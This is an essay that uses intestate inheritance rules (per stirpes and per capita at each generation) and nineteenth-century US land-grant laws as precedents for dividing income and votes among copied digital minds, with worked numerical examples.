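# Inheritance by Family Branch and Allocation by Household as Precedents for Sharing Resources among Copied Minds

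## Why copying a mind upsets equal shares

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, as a person or a dog is. Nobody knows whether any exist yet. If they gain claims on public money or a right to vote, copying becomes a political problem, because anyone with the hardware can copy a program as often as they like. Under a per-head rule, which gives every individual an equal share, a mind could enlarge its claim by copying itself. One answer is to give each family of copies a single share and let the family divide it. No society has tried this with digital minds, but courts and governments have long used similar rules for people when dividing estates among family branches, granting land to households, paying out tribal mineral income and issuing grain rations.

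### Minds, instances and lineages

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, gave a panel of experts a definition based on subjective experience, which covers simulated human brains as well as AI systems. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead uses outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality, an ability to learn and general intelligence, and leaves open whether the system feels anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system with no subjective experience could in principle be a person if it had the two capacities that the philosopher John Rawls required of a citizen, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. The definition determines which systems have claims, but it has little effect on the copying problem, which arises for any claimant that runs as software.

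An instance is one running digital mind. If an operator starts a second instance from the first one's stored data, the two begin with the same memories, character and goals, then diverge as different things happen to them. The second instance is called a copy. A lineage, or clan, is an original mind and all its copies, including copies of copies.

Real systems are less clear-cut than this. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a phone assistant in 2030 that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. They note that one model, Kimi K2.5, can already direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents. Copying also comes in degrees. An operator may copy only a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), or also its standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far as well.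 Two copies may each carry a different part of the original's psychology, so people will argue about who belongs to a lineage at all.

For present-day language models, philosophers do not even agree on what a single mind would be. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the main candidates:

- the model, meaning the abstract function that its architecture and weights define;
- a physical instance, meaning a piece of hardware running the model;
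- a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever hardware;
- a thread, meaning a chain of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other.

They favour the virtual instance, along with two newer candidates based on the personas that models adopt. A head count depends heavily on what counts as the mind. A million simultaneous conversations belong to one claimant if the mind is the model, but to a million claimants if it is the virtual instance.

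Even for a mind with clear boundaries, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a later list of explicitly tentative theses, proposes that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, a government that dismissed the second run as a mere duplicate would be ignoring half of the experience.

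### How soon such minds might exist

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median estimate was 90% for the chance that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% for the chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that someone would have created one by a given year rose from 4.5% for 2025 to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040, then more slowly to 50% for 2050 and 65% for the end of the century.

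Estimates varied widely between groups. For 2040, the digital-minds researchers and the AI and policy specialists each had a median of about 50%, the philosophers and other academics 35%, and the seven forecasters 15%. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds plausible or important. Existing systems are also hard to judge. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents a model for assessing AI consciousness that gives a probability of 0.397 on a reading of the evidence favorable to language models, and 0.005 on a less favorable one.

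The panel was asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans five years later and of a trillion humans ten years later, though a few members expected the growth to take centuries. One reason they offered for such fast growth is that an organisation with enough computing power to create one digital mind will have enough to run many. Caviola and Saad set no rule for telling one digital mind from the next because they struggled to find a suitable one. Shiller does estimate the number of individuals, and finds that they could number hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

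None of these figures deserves much weight on its own. The sharing problem depends only on the weaker premise that copying a mind will be cheap and quick compared with raising a child. Given enough hardware, this follows from the nature of software.

### The basic income and the ballot

Shulman and Bostrom argue that new hardware can pay for itself as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs, so their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. As minds multiply, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. One common proposal for people who lose their jobs to AI is a universal basic income, a regular, tax-funded payment to everyone.

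Suppose that digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do. If the government fixes the amount each recipient gets, the bill grows with every copy until the money runs out. If it fixes the budget and divides it equally, each payment falls below what a human needs to survive, and then towards what a digital mind needs to run. Dividing the money according to how much good it does is even worse for humans, since the sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this requires some mix of two unwelcome measures. A state could favour humans over minds with greater needs and at least equal moral status, or it could restrict digital reproduction in ways that would violate reproductive liberty if applied to people.

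Voting has the same problem, because with one vote per mind, elections go to whoever makes the most copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same worry about a rule of "one AI instance, one vote". A digital supermajority would also control transfer payments and property law, so even a government that had reserved an income for its human citizens could lose the power to maintain it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of minds.

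Simply giving copies less is hard to justify under a principle that both of these works by Bostrom and Shulman endorse as a test for fair treatment. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. An exact copy and its original seem to meet these conditions. But Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status does not require identical treatment in every respect, which leaves room for special rules about shares and votes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar position from Rawls. They would accept artificial persons as persons but reject extending human rights and duties to them unchanged, partly because identity and survival work so differently for software.

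Human families grow too, and nobody cuts the votes of a large family, but copied minds can multiply much faster. A human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to reach voting age, while a copied mind is an adult at once. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect that human societies would limit the practice, since otherwise it would soon bankrupt any welfare system. That seems right, so a rule against multiplying claims, such as their suggestion that the maker of a copy share a vote with it, need not rest on prejudice against machines.

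### Ten founders and 100 units

Suppose ten founding minds share an income of 100 units equally, so each receives 10. One of them then makes 90 copies of itself, so 91 of the 100 minds now belong to a single lineage.

| Rule | Copying clan's total | Each member of that clan | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any copying | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal share per head | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal share per lineage | 10 | about 0.11 | 10 |

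Equal shares per head give the clan 91 units and reduce each of the other nine founders from 10 units to 1, though those nine have done nothing. A lineage share goes to a whole lineage however many instances it has, so the nine keep 10 units each and the clan's 91 members split the remaining 10.

The damage starts well before the ninetieth copy. If the founder has made *k* copies, the per-head rule gives its clan 100(*k* + 1)/(10 + *k*) units. The first copy raises the clan's share from 10 units to about 18.2, and the eighth raises it to half the total. With one vote per mind, the ninth copy gives the clan a majority of ten votes out of nineteen. If the other founders were humans who needed 5 units each to live, the eleventh copy would put them below subsistence. Keeping the payment at 10 units per mind would require 1,000 units for the full hundred minds, ten times what the government has.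 Each copy adds less than the one before (the ninetieth adds only 0.09 units), so a clan that wanted only income would stop when another copy would cost more to run than it brought in. Cheaper hardware would let the clan make more copies before reaching that point.

The copying founder's own income also falls from 10 to 1, so copying benefits the founder only if it regards what its copies receive as its own gain. Many digital minds might see it that way. Bostrom and Shulman observe that an AI whose goals make no reference to itself can be copied to yield a population of agents that all want the same thing. Arbel and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent whose goals count as met only if that very agent meets them. To such an agent, a copy is another rival for the money. The temptation to copy therefore depends partly on psychology, but an owner who could collect the copies' income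 would profit whatever the copies wanted.

If all ten founders make 90 copies each, there are 910 minds. Each lineage is back at 10 units, and each mind has about 0.11, as little as members of the copying clan would have had under a lineage share. The lineage rule removes the incentive to copy for a larger share. But when only one founder copies, it gives a founder living alone ninety-one times as much as each member of the large clan, though their moral status may be equal and no copy chose to be made.

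### Three ways of counting and four questions

Counting by lineage is a form of counting by branch, known in estate law as per stirpes. A branch consists of people who share an ancestor. Officials have also often counted by household, meaning people who live together or draw on one budget at the time of registration. The difference matters because members of a household can rearrange themselves. Suppose a rule gives each household of minds an equal share, and the 91 members of the copying clan register as thirteen households of seven. With the nine other founders, that makes 22 households, and the clan collects about 59 units instead of the 10 it would have received as a single household. The extra 49 units are its splitting gain, the total amount a group gains by registering as several groups instead of one.

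Whether the claimants are heirs, settlers or programs, four questions bring out how a sharing rule works.

1. **What unit does the rule count?** It may be the head, the branch or the household, and the ten founders show how much turns on the choice.
2. **When does the roll close?** The roll is the list of those entitled to a share. If it closes the day before the copying, it holds ten names, and the copies get only what their founder passes on. If it closes the day after, it holds a hundred. An early closing date stops the copying game, but it also shuts out honest newcomers who are nobody's copies.
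3. **How is the share divided inside the unit?** Equal division gives each of the 91 clan members about 0.11. A founder who controlled the clan's income could keep 9 units and leave ninety copies to live on the last one, and the other lineages would see no difference in their own shares.
4. **What behaviour does the rule reward?** A per-head rule rewards copying and a household rule rewards splitting. A lineage rule rewards hiding one's descent: a single copy that passed itself off as an eleventh founder would collect about 9.1 units instead of 0.11.

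## Dividing an estate by family branch

Inheritance law has used a form of lineage share for almost two thousand years. When a person dies without a will, or intestate, a statute determines who gets the property. If one of the person's children has already died, that child's own children usually inherit instead. Legislators must choose whether a grandchild with no siblings should get as much as three cousins from another branch put together, or only as much as each of them. If the heirs were copied minds, that choice would determine whether a lineage could get a larger share by making more copies.

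### Three methods of division

A Wisconsin statute, which FindLaw reproduces, defines the main methods so that people writing wills can pick one by name. All of them exclude anyone who died leaving no living descendants.

- Strict per stirpes: make one equal share for each living child of the dead person, and one for each dead child who left living descendants. Living children keep their shares. A dead child's share goes to that child's own descendants, who divide it by the same method.
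- Modified per stirpes: skip every generation in which nobody is alive. Make the first division at the nearest generation with a survivor, with one share for each living member and one for each dead member who left descendants. A dead member's share stays within that member's branch.
- Per capita at each generation: make the first division at the nearest generation with a survivor, and give each living member one share. Then put the dead members' shares into a single pool and divide it among all their descendants as if they came from one person. Repeat until nothing is left.

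The statute also defines plain per capita distribution, which gives every living member of a group an equal share. This is the per-head rule under which the copying founder's clan received 91 of 100 units.

The Uniform Probate Code is a model statute on wills and estates that state legislatures can adopt with or without changes. The 1969 original used modified per stirpes. Section 2-106 of the 1990 revision replaced this with per capita at each generation. The drafters' official comment, which appears with the Massachusetts General Laws' *Representation*, compares the methods using a hypothetical family. G, who had three children (A, B and C), dies without a will. A has three children (U, V and W), B has one (X) and C has two (Y and Z).

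| Heir | Strict per stirpes | Modified per stirpes (1969 Code) | Per capita at each generation (1990 Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A and B dead, C alive* | | | |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| U, V, W | 1/9 each | 1/9 each | 1/6 each |
| *A, B and C all dead* | | | |
| X | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Y, Z | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| U, V, W | 1/9 each | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |

While C is alive, every method divides the estate into thirds and gives one to C. Under the 1969 Code, X gets all of B's third, and U, V and W split A's third equally. The 1990 Code pools the two thirds and gives a quarter of the pool to each of the four grandchildren whose parent has died. If only A had died, U, V and W would each get 1/9 of the estate under every method, because there would be only one dead child's share to divide.

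Suppose a woman outlives both her children, one of whom left a single child and the other three. Strict per stirpes divides her estate by branch, so the only child gets 1/2 and each of the three cousins gets 1/6. If the estate is instead divided by head, starting at the grandchildren, each of the four gets 1/4.

*What's My Share* (Potts, 1981) describes the estate of Ruth Pinkston, an Oklahoma woman whose nearest surviving relatives were fourteen nieces and nephews. Her sister Ethel had one child, Leon Brice, her brother Harry had seven, and another sibling, Dallas, had six. Brice asked the courts for a division by branch, which would have given him 1/3, Harry's children 1/21 each and Dallas's children 1/18 each. In 1979 the state's supreme court gave each of the fourteen 1/14.

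### From Rome to the 1990 Code

The Roman jurist Gaius explained strict per stirpes division, or division by branch, in his *Institutes*, a law textbook of the second century. Grandchildren took their dead father's portion. In Gaius's example, which almost exactly matches the small family above, one dead son had left one or two children and another had left three or four. The one or two took half the estate, and the three or four took the other half.

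England's Statute of Distribution of 1670 likewise let the descendants of a dead child take that child's share, and American states modeled their own laws on it. The state laws were often vague, and judges interpreted them differently. *Public Attitudes About Property Distribution at Death and Intestate Succession Laws* (Fellows, Simon and Rau, 1978) counted 17 jurisdictions that seemed to use strict per stirpes, but warned that the count was uncertain because statutes were ambiguous and few cases had been decided.

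By then the Code's own method was being criticized. In a 1971 article, the law professor Lawrence Waggoner proposed an alternative, per capita at each generation, which North Carolina already used. As Fellows and colleagues report, the article persuaded the Code's editorial board to recommend the change in 1975, and it was adopted in the 1990 revision, whose reporter, or chief drafter, was Waggoner. Several states, including Maine, have since enacted the rule in nearly the same words.

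### Why lawmakers choose one method over another

Gaius's reason for dividing by branch was that grandchildren stand in their parent's place. One attraction is that a branch gets the same amount whether the parent dies just before the grandparent or just after. Suppose that in the official example, with A dead and C alive, B outlives G by a few months and leaves everything to X. X then gets B's third. If B dies a few months before G instead, X still gets a third under strict per stirpes, but only a sixth under the 1990 Code. It is hard to see why X's share should be halved because B died a few months earlier.

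Potts finds two possible purposes behind division by branch. A legislature may want to treat each family line evenly, or it may assume that most people would want their closest living relatives to benefit first. She thinks treating family lines evenly reflects an outdated view of the family. She also argues that this cannot have been Oklahoma's purpose, because the state's statute gives grandchildren equal shares whenever all the heirs are grandchildren.

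People's presumed wishes are now the standard justification for intestacy law in general. Hirsch (2023), in *A Battle of Wills*, describes the orthodox view that a default rule should match what most property owners would probably have wanted, so that people of modest means need not pay for a will. On this view, lawmakers should choose between methods of division by surveying people's preferences.

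Waggoner argued that people equally closely related to the dead person should receive equal shares. The Code's drafters had claimed this aim since 1969, but modified per stirpes only sometimes achieves it. In the official example, C's survival raises X's share from 1/6 to 1/3 and cuts those of U, V and W from 1/6 to 1/9, although it doesn't change how closely any of them is related to G. A similar rule reduced Leon Brice's inheritance. If Dallas had outlived Ruth Pinkston, Oklahoma law would have divided her estate by branch and Brice would have received his third. Pooling the dead members' shares removes the inequality between cousins.

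Pooling does this by dividing the money per head below the first division, so under per capita at each generation a large branch takes money from a small one. If A had left ten children instead of three, they would take ten elevenths of the pool, or about 61% of the whole estate, and X would get about 6%. This may be fair to ten human grandchildren, none of whom chose to have nine siblings. Nobody has ten children to get a bigger part of a grandparent's estate, and doing so would cost far more than it brought in. If copying were cheap, making more descendants for this purpose could be a sensible investment, so the reform that makes inheritance more equal among cousins would bring back the problem that a lineage share is meant to solve.

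### What people prefer

In surveys, most ordinary people favour equal shares within a generation. The drafters of the 1990 Code called the results of one survey striking. Of 761 respondents, 541 (71.1%) favoured per capita at each generation, 145 (19.1%) strict per stirpes and 70 (9.2%) the method of the 1969 Code. The drafters described it as a survey of clients by members of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, a body of estate lawyers. Hirsch found in Raymond Young's original article that only 361 of the respondents were clients. The other 400 were students in classes taught by the College's academic members. Per capita at each generation was still the majority choice among clients, at 66.2%, compared with 75.5% among students. Hirsch adds that three earlier surveys found even stronger support.

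In one of those earlier surveys, Fellows and colleagues interviewed 750 people by telephone in Alabama, California, Massachusetts, Ohio and Texas. They concluded that a modern statute should give equal shares to descendants of the same generation. People with smaller estates were more likely than those with larger ones to treat grandchildren equally.

Lawyers' impressions of their clients are less reliable. In the debates over the first Code, a leading Chicago estate planner argued that his clients preferred division by families. Richard Wellman, the Code's chief drafter, replied that in his experience clients prefer whatever the lawyer presents as normal. Fellows and colleagues found that none of the will and trust forms supplied by Chicago's major banks offered per capita at each generation, so a client there who wanted it would have had to ask.

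More recent research suggests that people care about descent, but less consistently than the statutes follow it. Hirsch (2022), in *When Beneficiaries Predecease*, examined what people want if someone named in their will dies before them. For blood relatives, most respondents wanted the gift to pass to the dead person's descendants only if that person was the respondent's child. Listokin and Morley (2023), in *A Survey of Preferences for Estate Distribution at Death Part 2*, asked a nationally representative sample of 9,000 American adults how they would divide their property. Respondents gave much less to parents than intestacy law does, and much more to siblings, more distant relatives and friends.

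A shared life matters as well as ancestry. Hirsch cites a 2018 poll of 109 stepparents. Of those whose stepchildren had grown up full-time in their home, 75% wanted to leave them at least as much as they would leave a biological or adopted child, compared with 37% of those whose stepchildren had grown up full-time with the other biological parent. The groups were small (44 and 30 people), but a later survey of 716 stepparents found the same pattern. People may likewise doubt that two copies belong in one lineage if they separated years ago and have had no contact since.

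All these surveys measure what owners want done with their own property. A basic income for digital minds would come out of public funds, so there would be no dead owner whose wishes could settle how to divide it. The two-thirds majority for per capita at each generation is therefore a good reason to put that rule in an intestacy statute, but a weak reason to use it for copies. The arguments from equality and from standing in a parent's place apply more directly, but they support different rules.

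### Disclaimers and adopted adults

An heir may refuse an inheritance, which lawyers call disclaiming it. The law then usually treats the heir as having died before the person who left the estate. The official comment to section 2-106 shows how an heir could use this rule to increase their family's share. Suppose G dies with one living child, A, who has two children, X and Y. G's other child, B, died earlier and left one child, Z. Normally A and Z each take half. If A disclaims and the court divides the whole estate as though A were dead, the grandchildren are the first generation with a survivor, so X, Y and Z get 1/3 each. This raises the share of A's side from 1/2 to 2/3 at Z's expense.

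The drafters closed this loophole by having the court treat A as dead only for the purpose of passing on A's own half, which goes to X and Y at 1/4 each, while Z keeps 1/2. The Code's disclaimer rules moved to a new part in 2002, but their substance stayed the same, according to the updated comment in *Section 2-106. Representation. Uniform Probate Code*. Under strict per stirpes the trick would never have worked, since A's branch would get half whether A was alive or dead. The loophole exists because the other two methods can switch from counting branches to counting heads when somebody dies.

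A digital mind could get around the patch by really shutting down. Suppose that, of the ten founders with 10 units each, one has made ninety copies and is still running, while another has shut down and left a single copy, which now collects that founder's 10 units. Under per capita at each generation, the first founder can raise its clan's income by deleting itself. The two founders' 20 units are then pooled and divided equally among 91 copies, so each gets about 0.22. The ninety copies together collect about 19.8 units, while the lone copy's income falls from 10 to 0.22. Few parents would die to improve their children's inheritance, but a program whose copies share its memories and goals might lose very little by shutting down. Under strict per stirpes, the ninety copies would share 10 units and the lone copy would keep its 10.

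Adopting an adult is the closest thing in family law to making a copy, because it creates a fully grown heir at once. Under the Code, adopted children inherit equally with other children, and Hirsch points out that people adopted as adults have the same rights as those adopted as minors. He finds this questionable, though nobody has surveyed what property owners want in such cases. Adult adoption could greatly increase a branch's share. If B had adopted three adult friends before dying in the official example, with C alive, seven grandchildren would share the pool instead of four, and each would receive 2/21 of the estate. B's branch would receive 8/21 (about 38%) instead of 1/6.

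Under strict per stirpes division, the three friends would add nothing to B's third, but adoption could still preserve a childless heir's share. If a child dies without descendants, the other branches absorb that child's share. A childless heir can prevent this by adopting one adult. A founder about to shut down could likewise preserve its lineage's share by leaving one copy behind. If it left none, the other nine lineages would get about 11.1 units each instead of 10. A lineage could therefore keep its share for as long as anybody keeps a backup.

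Courts have mostly refused to let people use adult adoption to add beneficiaries to someone else's will or trust. In *Minary v. Citizens Fidelity Bank* (1967), Alfred Minary had adopted his wife so that she could inherit as an heir under his mother's trust, and Kentucky's highest court did not allow it. Under the Code, a person adopted as an adult now usually counts as the adopter's child in a third person's will only if the adopter was a stepparent or foster parent, or had acted as a parent while the adoptee was a minor. This rule works because a judge can tell real parenting from a relationship that exists only on paper. It would be less help with copies, since a copy made purely to collect money descends from its original as much as any other copy does.

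### Where the branches begin

The root is the ancestor or generation at which the division into branches starts. Two American courts placed it differently under statutes with the same key wording. Both statutes provided that descendants of the same degree share equally and "otherwise" take "by right of representation", meaning in a dead ancestor's place. Potts illustrates the disagreement with the example of Martha, whose children, John and Mary, are dead. John had two children: Judith, who is alive, and Joseph, who died leaving Jacob and Janice. Mary had one child, Martin, who died leaving Mildred.

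| Heir | Root at Martha's children | Root at her grandchildren | Root at her grandchildren, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judith | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mildred | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Jacob, Janice | 1/8 each | 1/6 each | 2/9 each |

In *Balch v. Stone* (1889), the Massachusetts court placed the root at the grandchildren. It admitted that a strict grammatical reading supported the opposite result, but refused to believe that the legislature meant living grandchildren to receive unequal shares merely because another grandchild had died and left children. In *Maud v. Catherwood* (1945), a California court followed the grammar and placed the root at the children. Judge S. Clinton Hastings had set up a trust that would end only when he, his wife and all seven of their children were dead. This ensured that none of his children would be alive when the money was divided, but Hastings did not state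 whether the division should still start at their generation.

The two answers cannot be mixed. Potts shows that the shares would add up to more than the estate if Judith took 1/3 as one of three grandchildren while the other shares were calculated with the root at Martha's children. Mildred would take 1/2, and Jacob and Janice 1/8 each, bringing the total to 13/12 of the estate.

State legislatures have since written different definitions. In Wisconsin, a gift to descendants "by representation" normally means strict per stirpes. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Representation; per capita at each generation; per stirpes* defines the phrase as per capita at each generation in wills and trusts signed after January 1, 1997. If G had left everything to G's descendants "by representation" and C were the only child still alive, X would get 1/3 in Wisconsin and 1/6 in Hawaii.

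A rule for copied minds would need a definition at least as careful, because software often has ancestors its users don't know about. Suppose five of the ten founders turn out to be copies of one earlier program. If the root stays at the founders, each still gets 10 units. If it moves back to the earlier program, there are six lineages with about 16.7 units each. The five related founders then get about 3.3 units each, and the other five get about 16.7 each. If the root moves back to a widely used base model, most of the world's digital minds could fall into a single lineage.

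A root that moves forward in time is just as dangerous. Suppose one founder leaves ninety copies, the other nine leave one copy each, and then all ten founders shut down. Under modified per stirpes, the first generation with a survivor is the 99 copies. Each gets an equal share, so the large clan collects about 90.9 units out of 100, almost exactly what it would get under a per-head rule. Per capita at each generation gives the same result. Strict per stirpes, with the root fixed at the ten founders, limits the clan to 10 units. A lineage share therefore needs a root that stays fixed when the founders shut down, a feature many American legislatures have abandoned for human heirs.

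### When the original is still alive

Under all these methods, a descendant gets no share if an ancestor between them and the deceased is still alive. The Wisconsin and Hawaii statutes both include this rule. If A, B and C all survive G, each takes 1/3, and the six grandchildren get nothing.

The usual assumption is that parents will look after their own children, and Fellows and colleagues observe that a parent will probably use an inheritance for the grandchildren's benefit anyway. Hirsch reads the surveys as showing that most people support barring grandchildren from inheriting while their parent is alive, but not by an overwhelming margin. When an earlier study in Illinois asked people to divide their estate between an adult child and that child's own child, 55% gave everything to the adult child. In the five-state poll, when one grandchild was inheriting in place of a dead parent, the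 most common choice was to also give something to a grandchild whose parent was alive.

Courts have tried dividing gifts without this bar. Under an old English presumption that New York courts followed, a gift to someone's "issue" meant an equal share for every living descendant, including those whose parents also received a share. A gift to the issue of a woman with two living children, eight grandchildren and six great-grandchildren would have been split into sixteen equal parts. Judges disliked the results so much that they would abandon the presumption at the slightest hint that the giver had wanted something else. In 1921, New York's legislature replaced it with division by branch for later gifts.

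For copied minds the bar causes a different difficulty. Most human heirs outlive their parents, but a copy typically begins life while its original is still running, and neither has a natural lifespan. Applied literally, an inheritance rule would give the founder with ninety copies all 10 units and the copies nothing while the founder kept running. The copies would depend on the founder's generosity and would have a financial reason to want it shut down. When it shut down, they would get about 0.11 units each. If each of them later left copies, the shares would keep shrinking, a process called fractionation that has caused serious trouble with inherited land.

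It may also be unclear which instance is the ancestor. A parent is older than a child and has a separate body, while two instances running from the same stored file may differ only in an entry in the operator's records. An operator who could alter those records, or who shut down the original and kept the copy, could decide which of them inherits.

Inheritance law avoids most of this because it transfers a dead person's property once, whereas a basic income or a vote has to be divided repeatedly among living minds. Strict per stirpes with a fixed root can set the total for each lineage, but dividing that total between a living original and its copies requires another rule. One candidate is a divided-weight rule, under which whoever makes a copy must split their existing share or vote with it.

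## United States land grants to heads of household

People can rearrange their households more easily than heirs can change the branches through which an estate passes, because births and deaths have usually settled those branches. When the United States gave away land in the nineteenth century, the acreage often depended on whether the claimant was single, married or the head of a family, so people could marry, or delay marrying, to get more land. On Indian reservations, heirs then inherited each claimant's land in smaller and smaller shares. A lineage's income would be divided in a similar way if every copy had to split its share with the copies it made.

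### Acreage under three laws

Federal surveyors divided public land into sections of 640 acres, or one square mile, and the government distributed it in fractions of a section. The Oregon Donation Land Claim Act of 1850 offered free land to settlers who lived on it and farmed it for four years. A man who was in the territory by December 1 of that year could claim 320 acres if he was single and 640 if he was married. Men who arrived during the next three years could claim half as much. Half of a couple's land belonged to the wife in her own right, and a federal official recorded which half was hers.

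A bachelor could still get the married amount if he married by a deadline. Early settlers had until December 1, 1851, later ones had a year from their arrival, and a man who turned 21 in the territory had a year from that birthday. According to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Oregon Donation Land Act*, Congress amended the law in 1853 to give widows rights to claims and extend the offer to 1855, and again in 1854 to cut the residence requirement to one year. According to the Oregon History Project, settlers had filed for 7,437 titles covering more than 2.5 million acres by the time the offer expired.

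The act was open only to white settlers and, among those already there, people of mixed white and Native American descent, so it excluded Black settlers and Native people with no white ancestry. The land was still tribal land, since Congress had not yet ratified a treaty with any of the tribes living on it. The act set no amount for a single woman, so until the amendment for widows, a woman could get land only as a wife.

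Under the Homestead Act of 1862, anyone who headed a family or was at least 21 could claim up to 160 acres. Milestone Documents' *Homestead Act* points out that the law's wording ("any person", "he or she") allowed women who met either test to claim land on their own. A married woman normally could not, because land officials treated her husband as the head of the family. Claimants also had to be citizens, or immigrants who had formally declared their intent to become citizens. This kept out most Native Americans, as well as Chinese immigrants, whom federal law did not allow to naturalize. The act also barred anyone who had taken up arms against the United States, which in 1862 meant Confederates.

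The Dawes Act of 1887 authorized the President to divide reservations, which Native American tribes already held in common, into individual holdings called allotments. The statute, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, gave 160 acres to each head of a family, 80 to each single adult and each orphan, and 40 to every other child. If a reservation was too small, every allotment shrank in proportion. A wife received nothing in her own name. In 1891 Congress replaced this scale with 80 acres for each person, regardless of age, sex or family position. A couple with three children would have received 280 acres under the first version and 400 under the second.

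### Marrying for land, or waiting

The table shows the total acreage open to a man and a woman who were both old enough to claim and had no children.

| Law | Both single | Married to each other | Effect of marrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, settled by December 1850 | 320 (all his) | 640 | +320 |
| Oregon, later arrivals | 160 (all his) | 320 | +160 |
| Homestead Act, 1862 | 320 | 160 | −160 |
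| Dawes Act, 1887 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Dawes Act as amended in 1891 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

Oregon's rule gave settlers a reason to marry quickly. A man who married got no more land in his own name, because the extra half went to his wife, but he could expect to farm both halves. An earlier settler government had already granted homesteads of 640 acres, according to The Legal Genealogist's *A double-edged sword*, so a bachelor on one of them stood to lose half of it unless he married by the deadline. Pioneer histories describe girls marrying in their early teens. It is hard to tell how many of these marriages the law caused, because men greatly outnumbered women in early Oregon and some girls would have married young anyway.

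The Homestead Act had the opposite effect. Two single people could claim 320 acres between them, but a married couple could claim only 160, a splitting gain of 160 acres. But claimants had to live on their land for five years to get title, and officials assumed that a husband and wife had only one home. Some engaged couples therefore took adjoining claims and put off the wedding until both had title. In 1914, Congress allowed a man and a woman who had each met the requirements for at least a year before marrying to keep both claims while living on one. A couple who married before either filed still got a single claim.

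Under both versions of the Dawes Act, marrying did not change the total land a couple received. In 1887 a family head's 160 acres happened to equal two single adults' shares, so a couple who married before the allotment lost nothing overall, but the bride's 80 acres went to the groom. The 1891 version allotted land by person instead of by household. It also raised the land a child added to a family from 40 acres to 80, though few parents could have timed a birth to the government's allotment order.

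Changing one's household by marrying is slow and serious, but digital minds might be able to change theirs by editing a register, so rules like these would probably influence them much more. The Homestead Act's rule would reward splitting into more households, as it did for the clan that registered as thirteen. The nearest equivalent of the Oregon rule would give a copy no claim of its own but give extra resources to any household that took it in. Oregon's rule limited a settler to one wife, but founders would take in as many copies as their rule allowed.

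Congress tried to stop people from claiming land through others. Anyone who settled in Oregon after December 1, 1850 had to swear that the land was for their own use, that they were not acting for somebody else and that they had not agreed to sell it. A false oath was perjury, and a contract to sell the land before the title came through was void. Two disinterested witnesses also had to confirm that the claimant had lived on the land and farmed it for the full term. The residence requirement was probably the better protection, because a person can live in only one place at a time and a sham claim took up years of somebody's life. A founder with ninety copies could meet that requirement by having a different copy live on each claim.

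### How an allotment splits

The Dawes Act was meant to turn Native Americans into farmers and absorb them into white society. The National Archives note that some of the allotted land was desert or near-desert, that many of the new owners did not want to farm, and that those who did often could not afford tools, animals or seed. The government could buy reservation land left after allotment and pass it to settlers in tracts of up to 160 acres. About 90 million acres left Native ownership between 1887 and 1934, when Congress ended allotment, according to *Examining the Opportunities and Challenges of Land Consolidation in Indian Country* (Degenfelder and Broman, 2024), a briefing for Republican members of a House committee. The 1887 act exempted several tribes, including the Cherokees and the Osage (whose mineral income Congress later tied to a 1906 roll), but later laws extended allotment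 to them.

A child qualified for an allotment only if born before the President ordered the child's reservation divided. Each reservation therefore had a closed roll, and people born later could get land only from someone on the roll, usually by inheriting part of an allotment.

The government held the allotments in trust, at first for 25 years and later indefinitely. This protected the owners from buyers who might cheat them, but it also meant that heirs often could not sell the land or physically divide it. When an owner died, the inheritance law of the surrounding state determined who inherited and how much. Suppose a man with 160 acres leaves four children, and each of his descendants also has four.

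1. When he dies, each child inherits a quarter of the whole tract. No child owns a particular 40 acres. Lawyers call such a share an undivided interest.
2. When the children die, sixteen grandchildren own 1/16 each.
3. When the grandchildren die, there are 64 owners with 1/64 each. Two generations later there are 1,024.

Smaller families would only slow this down, since the number of owners doubles every generation even if each owner has just two children. People also inherit from both parents and sometimes from uncles and aunts, so they collect small interests in many tracts. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) that on the Lake Traverse Reservation of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Sioux, the average tract had 196 owners and the average owner had interests in 14 tracts.

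The Court's most extreme example was Tract 1305, 40 acres worth about $8,000. Its 439 owners shared $1,080 a year in income. The largest owner received $82.85 a year, while two thirds of the owners received less than a dollar, including a third who received less than five cents. The common denominator needed to express everybody's share was 3,394,923,840,000. The smallest owner was due one cent every 177 years, for a share equal to about 13 square inches of land. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that manages trust land, estimated the cost of administering the tract at $17,560 a year, more than sixteen times its income and more than twice its market value.

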